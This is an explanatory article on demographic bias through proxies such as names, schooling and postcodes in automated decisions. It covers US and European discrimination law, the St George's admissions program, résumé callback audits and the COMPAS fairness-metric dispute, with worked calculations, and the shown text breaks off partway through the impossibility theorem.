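# Demographic bias through names, schooling and other proxies in automated decisions

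## Proxies, protected groups and two meanings of discrimination

Demographic bias in automated decisions is a systematic difference in how computer systems treat people of different races, sexes, ages or other groups. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to approve loans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Some are scoring rules written by people. Others are statistical models, which developers build by having a computer find the patterns in thousands of past cases that best predict a result. Developers usually leave race and sex out of the inputs, but a system can still treat a group worse because a person's first name, school, home address or work history carries information about whether they belong to it.

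Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids basing certain decisions on them. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. Some proxies are much stronger than others. A first name often makes a person's sex almost certain, while a postcode usually only makes some races more or less likely.

### Decisions, outcomes and errors

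Suppose a call centre wants fewer people to quit in their first year. It buys a model that flags likely quitters and, before relying on it, tests it on 200 current employees whose first-year outcomes are already known.

| | Quit within a year | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No flag | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

In this example, the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, is quitting within a year. The base rate is the share of a group that has that outcome, which here is 40 of 200, or 20%. If the centre had hired only the people without a flag, the selection rate (the share of a group that gets the favourable decision) would have been 150 of 200, or 75%.

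The model flagged 20 of the 160 people who stayed, a false positive rate of 12.5%, and failed to flag 10 of the 40 who quit, a false negative rate of 25%. An applicant who is wrongly flagged loses a job she would have kept, while the employer is left with a vacancy when the model misses someone who quits. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who quit, is 30 of 50, or 60%.

These figures are easy to mix up because the same 20 people make up 12.5% of those who stayed and 40% of those flagged. Rival standards of fairness compare groups on such figures. They include calibration (a score of 30%, for example, means a 30% risk in every group) and equalized odds (both error rates are equal across groups).

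The table also depends on the centre having hired everyone in it. Once the centre starts turning away people with a flag, it can no longer learn which of them would have stayed, so it can't count the false positives.

### Why hiding the attribute leaves the disparity in place

Take 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. School X taught 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and everyone else went to school Y. The model has no field for group. It approves 60% of applicants from X and 30% of those from Y, and within each school it approves both groups at the same rate. The overall approval rates are then:

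- Group A: (0.80 × 60%) + (0.20 × 30%) = 54%
- Group B: (0.20 × 60%) + (0.80 × 30%) = 36%

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, this is 36/54, or 0.67.

The gap of 18 percentage points is the 30-point difference between the schools' approval rates multiplied by the 60-point difference between the groups' attendance at X. It disappears only if one of those differences is zero. The calculation does not depend on whether the model has a field for group.

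Deleting the school field may not help much either. Suppose that 90% of people from X and 10% of people from Y live in one postcode, and that the model now approves 60% of applicants from that postcode and 30% of the rest. If group makes no difference to where people from the same school live, 74% of group A and 26% of group B live in that postcode. The model then approves 52.2% of group A and 37.8% of group B. The gap is 14.4 points, so removing the school field has closed a fifth of the original gap.

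### How a proxy enters a system

Proxies enter most visibly through inputs such as school and postcode, but they can also enter through the target variable. Organisations rarely record what they care about, so developers predict something related, such as a supervisor's rating instead of good work, an arrest instead of a crime, or medical spending instead of illness. Suppose half of each group does good work, but supervisors give a good rating to every good worker in group A and only 80% of good workers in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% for group A and 40% for group B, and this disparity exists before developers choose any inputs. Testing the model's accuracy against the same ratings will not expose it.

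Bias can also enter through past decisions that developers use as training data. If recruiters spent years passing over people from school Y because they associated it with group B, a model that predicts whom the recruiters would have picked will also mark down people from Y. This overlaps with the problem of choosing a target, since the target is often a past decision. But past decisions also determine who appears in the data. A firm that never hired from Y has no performance records for people from Y, however honest its supervisors are. Deleting an input neither corrects the recruiters' past decisions nor supplies the missing records.

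Deleting a variable that reveals group membership can make a model less accurate, because the variable may also legitimately predict the outcome. In the example of the two schools, if 60% of people from X and 30% of people from Y do well in the job, whichever group they belong to, the model's approval rates match the facts, and 54% of group A and 36% of group B would do well. If instead 45% from each school do well, the school field adds a disparity and no accuracy. The approval rates are identical in the two cases, so distinguishing them requires data on job performance.

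Most real variables probably fall somewhere in between. Nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the unit of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law. The office offers this as a reason to limit employers' liability, but the observation holds even if one rejects that argument. An employer that deleted every variable correlated with race, sex or age would have to give up education, experience and most test scores, leaving it little basis for choosing among applicants.

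### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two notions of discrimination, and the use of proxies can be hard to classify as either. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Refusing group B outright is the plain case, but choosing people from school X in order to keep group B out also counts because the motive is discriminatory. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification, even if there is no discriminatory motive.

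The second notion entered employment law with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case about schooling as a proxy for race. Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any of the four operating departments. From 1955 it required a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor. When it dropped the racial bar in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to transfers out of Labor. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor.

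In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, an impact ratio of about 0.35. The Court attributed the difference in how Black and white people fared under the company's requirements to inferior, segregated schools. It found no link between the requirements and job performance. The company had adopted them without seriously studying whether such a link existed, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotion.

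The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Supreme Court let that finding stand but ruled for the workers, reasoning that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black applicants only by showing that it related to job performance. Duke Power's history also shows the problem with relying on past decisions. No Black employee held a job in an operating department until August 1966, so a model trained before then on who had worked in those departments would have had only white examples of success.

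Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. It did so partly to reverse a 1989 ruling, *Wards Cove*, that had left the burden of persuasion on the worker even over business justification. As the Office of Legal Counsel sets out the statute, a case now runs in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
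3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

In the two-school example, an applicant from group B would point to the school criterion and the ratio of 0.67. The employer would reply with evidence that people from X do better in the job. The applicant might then produce a short work-sample test that predicts performance just as well and selects the two groups at closer rates. Such a test is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity. This argument is especially strong for software, because trying a second model costs far less than redesigning a factory's promotion system.

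Lawyers disagree about the purpose of the disparate impact test. The Office of Legal Counsel reads it as a way to uncover practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and concludes that any practice with a plausible link to the job should survive. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court accepted that there was no discriminatory intent and still found a violation. The office responds that the circumstances at Duke Power carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and the date the company introduced its tests gives that some support. The disagreement matters a great deal for automated systems, which can produce disparities that nobody intended. The office's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still face disparate impact claims.

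The two notions can also conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outperformed others, because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable. Anyone who adjusts a model to narrow a racial gap has to take that ruling into account.

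### The four-fifths rule

Neither *Griggs* nor the 1991 law specifies how large a disparity must be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted a working threshold in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). They generally do not treat a higher ratio as such evidence.

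The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below the 80% line. Group B in the two-school example, at 67%, also falls below it. To reach 80%, the model would have to approve just over 41% of applicants from Y instead of 30%, and the two groups' approval rates would still differ by about 11 points.

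The agencies call the 80% figure a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, and their own examples show that it can mislead in either direction. Neither a ratio above 80% nor one below it settles whether a practice is legal. A ratio below 80% is relevant only to the first step of the legal test, and an employer who can justify the practice may keep it unless someone shows a better alternative.

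If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, the same as with the two schools. But it rests on only four hires, and the EEOC would not demand a justification on that evidence alone. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would no longer be a credible explanation for the same ratio.

The opposite failure occurs when nearly everyone passes. If a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact if the sample were large enough to be reliable. How large a disparity looks can therefore depend on whether one compares pass rates or exclusion rates.

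The rule also has gaps in what it compares. The EEOC has employers compare men with women, and racial groups with one another, but does not require a separate comparison for, say, Black women. If the hiring process as a whole passes, the agencies usually do not examine its parts, so they can miss a skewed résumé filter when a later stage offsets it.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive has no counterpart to the 80% figure. Justification also depends on whether a less harmful rule is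 available, since a measure is hardly necessary if a milder one would do. Under Title VII, by contrast, the worker must prove that an alternative exists.

A proxy can also be so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using it counts as direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because the law defined pension age by sex, even though the council had meant only to help pensioners.

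## Names as a source of discrimination by people and by an early program

Around 1979, St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a program that inferred applicants' race from their names and used it to score them. The school's vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, was one of the assessors who read written applications, a stage at which about three-quarters of applicants were rejected. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote rules to imitate their decisions. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would also make selection more consistent.

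The national application form had no question about race. The program deduced it from surname and place of birth, as *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains. It labelled each applicant "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" and gave the second group worse scores. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

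In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across an administrator running the program and asked him to enter one application twice, first as a white man's and then as a non-white woman's. Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, recalls that the score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator said the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

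Before relying on the program, the school tested it in 1979 by having both the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants. They agreed 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Because the assessors were biased, this agreement was no evidence that the program was fair. The agreement rate was also a poor way to detect the effect of the program's penalties. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year, or 3%, may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. A program without the penalties might therefore have matched the assessors almost as well.

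A minister told Parliament that the commission had published its report on 25 February 1988, and that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but did not serve the formal notice that the law allowed. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

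St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial described this as worrying because it raised the question of what was happening at schools where the selectors' habits were not written down in a program.

### How a correspondence audit works

Collier could run his test because a program will score the same form twice. An employer who has read a résumé cannot forget it and read it again under another name. A correspondence audit gets around this by sending matched applications to many employers:

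1. Researchers write realistic résumés and choose names that most people associate with one group.
2. For each vacancy they pick two comparable résumés and decide at random which one gets which group's name.
3. They send both and record whether the employer gets in touch with each applicant.
4. They subtract one group's callback rate from the other's. The result is the callback gap, here always white minus Black or male minus female.

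The résumés in a pair usually differ in layout, schools and past employers, because identical copies would reveal the experiment. One résumé may therefore be better than the other, but researchers assign names at random, so the better one has a Black name about as often as a white one. Over many vacancies, the differences between résumés average out, leaving the name as the only systematic difference. Sending both résumés to the same employer controls for differences between employers, since both applicants face the same recruiter and competition.

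A small British experiment of the early 1990s shows what the pairs reveal. Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel (2025), in *Beyond unconscious bias*, recount how two doctors, Esmail and Everington, applied for 23 junior hospital posts with pairs of equivalent CVs, one under an English name and one under an Asian name. For 11 posts the hospital shortlisted neither applicant, for six it shortlisted both, and for six it shortlisted only the English name. It never shortlisted only the Asian name. (Police arrested the two doctors and charged them with making false applications.)

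English names were shortlisted in 12 of 23 cases and Asian names in 6 of 23. In 17 of the 23 pairs, both names had the same result, so they give no evidence of a preference. The whole gap comes from the other six pairs, in which only the English name was shortlisted. If names made no difference, each of these six pairs would be equally likely to favor either name. The chance of all six favoring the same name would then be 1 in 32, or about 0.03, which is the published significance level.

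For larger samples, researchers often use McNemar's test, which *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies to language models. If *b* pairs split one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). The formula leaves out pairs that did not split, but those pairs do affect the size of the gap in percentage points. If the doctors had applied for another 100 posts and heard nothing from any of them, the six split pairs would have been just as one-sided, but the gap would have fallen from 26 points to about five.

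### Callback gaps in the United States

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known American audit. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which failed this check.

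Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The gap of 3.2 points was about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, so the gap was wider among stronger résumés. It was no smaller among employers that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers.

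Most employers (83%) called back none of their applicants. White applicants did better at 111 employers and Black applicants at 46. Those 46 did not necessarily prefer Black applicants, because each employer saw different résumés and chance can produce a split in either direction. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalyzes the data, allowing for chance, and estimates that at least half of the employers that called back some but not all of their four applicants discriminated by race.

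Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

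| | Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 108 large firms, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Callback rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Callback rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Callback gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The gap in percentage points fell by about a third between the two experiments, but the relative gap fell much more, from 50% more callbacks for white names to 9% more. Much of the relative decline is due to the higher callback rate in the later experiment. Kline and colleagues cite two other recent audits with gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, which amounted to 17% and 23% of the Black callback rate because callbacks were rarer in those audits. They also suggest that very large employers may be less biased.

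An impact ratio of 0.92 would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule, but passing over an applicant because of the race her name suggests is disparate treatment, and the rule does not make any amount of that acceptable.

Later papers give different figures for the 2022 result. The original paper reports a raw difference of 2.0 percentage points and an adjusted one of 2.05, which its text rounds to 2.1. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also uses 2.1, but Gao and colleagues give 1.6, which they describe as the gap after controlling for employer and occupation. Such controls should barely change the figure, because nearly every job received equal numbers of Black and white names. The original paper's 2.1 is therefore the safer figure to compare with audits of software.

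### A few firms account for much of the gap

Companies differed widely from this average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Discrimination was about as concentrated among the firms studied as income is among American households. The estimated gap averaged 4.0 points at car dealers and related businesses but only about one point at banks.

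Identifying the firms responsible is harder. Even with about 1,000 applications per firm, the margin of error on a single firm's gap is often as large as the average gap, so some of the 108 firms will show large gaps by chance. The researchers therefore set a cutoff at which they expected no more than 5% of the firms they flagged not to be discriminating. They flagged 23 firms, about one of them probably by mistake. The 23 firms account for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), graded 97 of the firms. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps.

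The differences do not seem to come mainly from vendors' screening algorithms, because gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the companies' application websites. Firms that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of a centralised personnel department, had much smaller racial gaps.

Men and women received callbacks at almost exactly the same rate overall, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the gaps at particular types of employer. The estimated gap was 6.1 points in favour of women at clothing shops and 3.4 points in favour of men at two wholesalers of durable goods.

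### What else a name conveys

The main objection to these experiments is that a name conveys more than race. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2004) used California birth records to show that distinctively Black names were associated with poorer families. Once they accounted for a child's circumstances at birth, the names did not predict worse outcomes in adulthood. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people more readily recognise a name as Black if it is common among the children of less educated Black mothers. Researchers who pick the most recognisable names may therefore also be picking names that suggest poverty. Keita and colleagues note that, according to Crabtree and colleagues (2023), people also infer income and citizenship from names. An employer who ignores an application from "Lakisha" might be reacting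 to class, and one who ignores an applicant with a foreign-sounding name might be worried about work permits or language.

Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether class, rather than race, explained their result. If it did, Black names that are common among better-educated mothers should get more callbacks than other Black names, but they found little relationship between mothers' education and callbacks. A good address should also help Black applicants more than white ones, because it would counter the assumption of poverty, but it did not. With far more data, Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in callback rates between individual first names of the same race and sex. In the 2023 follow-up, callback rates clustered around two values, one for white names and one for Black names.

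These replies are good but incomplete. Comparing Black names with one another cannot rule out that employers assume everyone with a Black name is poor, because that assumption would hurt all those applicants equally. The evidence on addresses is a more direct test. Even if employers do assume this, Kline and colleagues expect courts to treat a stereotype about the productivity of people with Black names as a pretext for discrimination. At St George's the excuse about language was weaker still, since everyone who applied through the British form would have had a good command of English.

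The objection is stronger when applied to generalising from the audits. Audits measure what happens to people with distinctive names, and many Black Americans do not have one. Losing a callback also does not necessarily do lasting harm to a career. An employer determined to discriminate will learn an applicant's race at the interview anyway, so a distinctive name only makes the rejection come sooner. That would be one way to reconcile the audits with Fryer and Levitt's finding about adult outcomes.

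### Hiding names from human readers

In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) worked with the French public employment service to test whether removing names from résumés reduces discrimination by employers. Firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed received either anonymous or ordinary résumés at random. Anonymity made these firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

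Their proposed explanation has two parts. Firms that volunteered were probably more favourable to minority candidates than firms that refused. And recruiters who could see a name seem to have been more forgiving of weak points in a minority candidate's résumé. Suppose a recruiter normally takes ten points off for a long spell out of work, but only four when she suspects that discrimination helped cause it. Without names, she takes ten off for everyone, and the group with more such spells falls behind. Because the firms were volunteers, the trial provides little evidence about those that discriminate most. If American patterns hold elsewhere, those are the few firms where anonymity could help most, and they may be the least likely to volunteer.

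Results from Sweden were more encouraging. In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, Åslund and Skans (2012) compared districts of Gothenburg's city government that introduced anonymous applications with districts that did not. Anonymity raised the chances of an interview for women and people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, so they still faced some obstacle at the interview stage.

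*Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) shows that deleting names did not reliably hide applicants' ethnicity at Leeds, contrary to the assumption in both studies. Staff removed names and nationalities from the forms, which was tedious because some names appeared up to 15 times. One of the two tutors who scored the forms could still identify nearly all the applicants from ethnic minorities, and anonymity did not improve the scores of applicants with non-European names.

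## The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between fairness metrics

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that American courts and corrections agencies use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied this. Both sides used the same scores and arrest records but compared different error figures. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot equalise all of those figures across groups that reoffend at different rates.

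COMPAS did not use race as an input, and none of the 137 items on Northpointe's questionnaire is about race. They cover matters such as whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take drugs and how often the defendant got into fights at school. Most of the items are not used to calculate the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances*, which Northpointe issued under its newer name, equivant. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) list the documented inputs to the general reoffending score: the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and work and education. Any of these can be a proxy for race. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is difficult to build such a score without items that correlate with race,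 such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters then used names and dates of birth to match these people to the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

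Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. The resulting counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

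| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flag, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| No flag, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| No flag, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged. ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal histories and later reoffending. In that comparison, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be flagged.

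In its reply, Northpointe looked instead at the defendants who were flagged. Of these, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. A judge can therefore draw much the same conclusion from a flag for a defendant of either race, and if anything the flag overstated the risk of white defendants slightly more. Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity in false positives was larger when only high scores counted. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

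Both comparisons matter, because a judge needs to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged anyway. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how a higher chance of a flag can lead to more jail time. If every flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an extra 13 days on average, compared with seven for their white counterparts. The difference is the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. She also found that differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of being flagged that white defendants had, and still had 1.7 times the odds after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

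### Errors in the data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the data that had gone unnoticed through three years of heavy use. Measuring reoffending over two years requires keeping only people whose records cover two years. The reporters applied this rule to people who had not reoffended but kept everyone who had, however recently COMPAS had scored them. As a result, the data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, nearly a third of all the reoffenders in it.

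Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of all flags were wrong. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely change. COMPAS therefore looks less reliable after the correction, but the dispute remains because the two groups' predictive values are still fairly close and their false positive rates are still far apart.

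The newsroom's regression is more doubtful than the raw error rates. Rudin and colleagues argue that, contrary to its documentation, COMPAS probably does not depend linearly on age. In their partial reconstruction, the raw score falls by 0.056 per year of age until about 33, by 0.032 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The regression used three broad age bands. If Black defendants tended to be younger than white defendants in the same band, part of the effect of age would have appeared as an effect of race. The researchers could not confirm their reconstruction because Northpointe keeps the formula secret, which they give as a reason to require transparent models.

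They also found that a simple model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A large disparity in error rates can therefore arise from a single variable that courts have long considered relevant, even without a questionnaire about friends and parents.

### Five definitions of group fairness

The dispute gave new importance to several definitions of fairness, most of which compare one conditional probability across groups. Let *G* be a person's group and *Y* the outcome, with *Y* = 1 for someone who reoffends. Let *F* = 1 mean that the person gets a flag, and let *S* be the score. P(*F* = 1 | *G*) is then the probability of a flag for members of group *G*. Each definition requires the probability beside it to be the same in every group:

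- Demographic parity, or equal selection rates: P(*F* = 1 | *G*).
- Equal opportunity, meaning that people with the favourable outcome have the same chance of the favourable decision: P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 0, *G*).
- Equalized odds, or equal error rates: both P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*) and P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G*).
- Predictive parity, or equal positive predictive values: P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G*).
- Calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G*) = *s* for every score *s*.

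Which error rate must be equal under equal opportunity depends on which outcome is favourable. With COMPAS, not reoffending is the favourable outcome, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. For a hiring model that predicts who will do the job well, the favourable outcome is *Y* = 1 and a positive prediction leads to a job, so it means equal false negative rates.

The version of calibration above requires each score to equal the actual risk. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group. Only the weaker version can apply to COMPAS, because its scores are ranks from 1 to 10.

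In the Broward County data, COMPAS roughly satisfies predictive parity and Chouldechova's version of calibration. It fails the other three definitions, including demographic parity, because 41% of Black defendants got a low score compared with 65% of white defendants, an impact ratio of 0.63. Chouldechova considers demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or need to select groups at equal rates.

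Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk above 50%, and the flagged people in one group all have a 55% risk while those in the other all have a 90% risk. A score that matched those risks would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictive values would be 55% for the first group and 90% for the second.

### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

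A short calculation connects the figures that each side in the COMPAS dispute relied on. It uses a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV).

1. *Np* people reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *Np*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which gives *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags.
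3. *N*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate.

The result is the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity involves no assumption about how anyone produced the flags. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,200 people:

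| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 600 | 300 |
| People with a flag | 480 | 240 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 180 |
| False flags | 120 | 60 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% for group A and 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 6.7% for group B. Flags are equally reliable in both groups and identify the same share of reoffenders, but a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

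The false positive rates can match only if another measure gets worse. To lower group A's rate to 6.7% while keeping its predictive value at 75%, the court could flag only 160 of its members, 120 of them correctly. It would then miss 480 of the group's 600 reoffenders, doubling the false negative rate to 80%. Raising group B's rate to 20% without changing its false negative rate would mean flagging another 120 people who will not reoffend. This would lower group B's predictive value to 50% without benefiting anyone in group A.

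Chouldechova made the same calculation for Broward County. If predictive values were kept equal, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. Using different cut-offs raises legal and practical problems.

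The identity also shows that most of the gap between Black and white false positive rates in Broward comes from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the Black false positive rate would have been 38%, compared with the actual 45% and the white rate of 23%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, an imbalance that the base rates did not make inevitable.

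ProPublica tried to answer the point about base rates with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders who were flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. The ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. But the ratio is (1 − FNR)/FPR, which by the identity equals (1 − *p*)/*p* × PPV/(1 − PPV), so groups with equal predictive values and different base rates must have different likelihood ratios too. ProPublica also said that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but in its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

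### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the stricter of the two versions above.
- Balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
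- Balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have the outcome.

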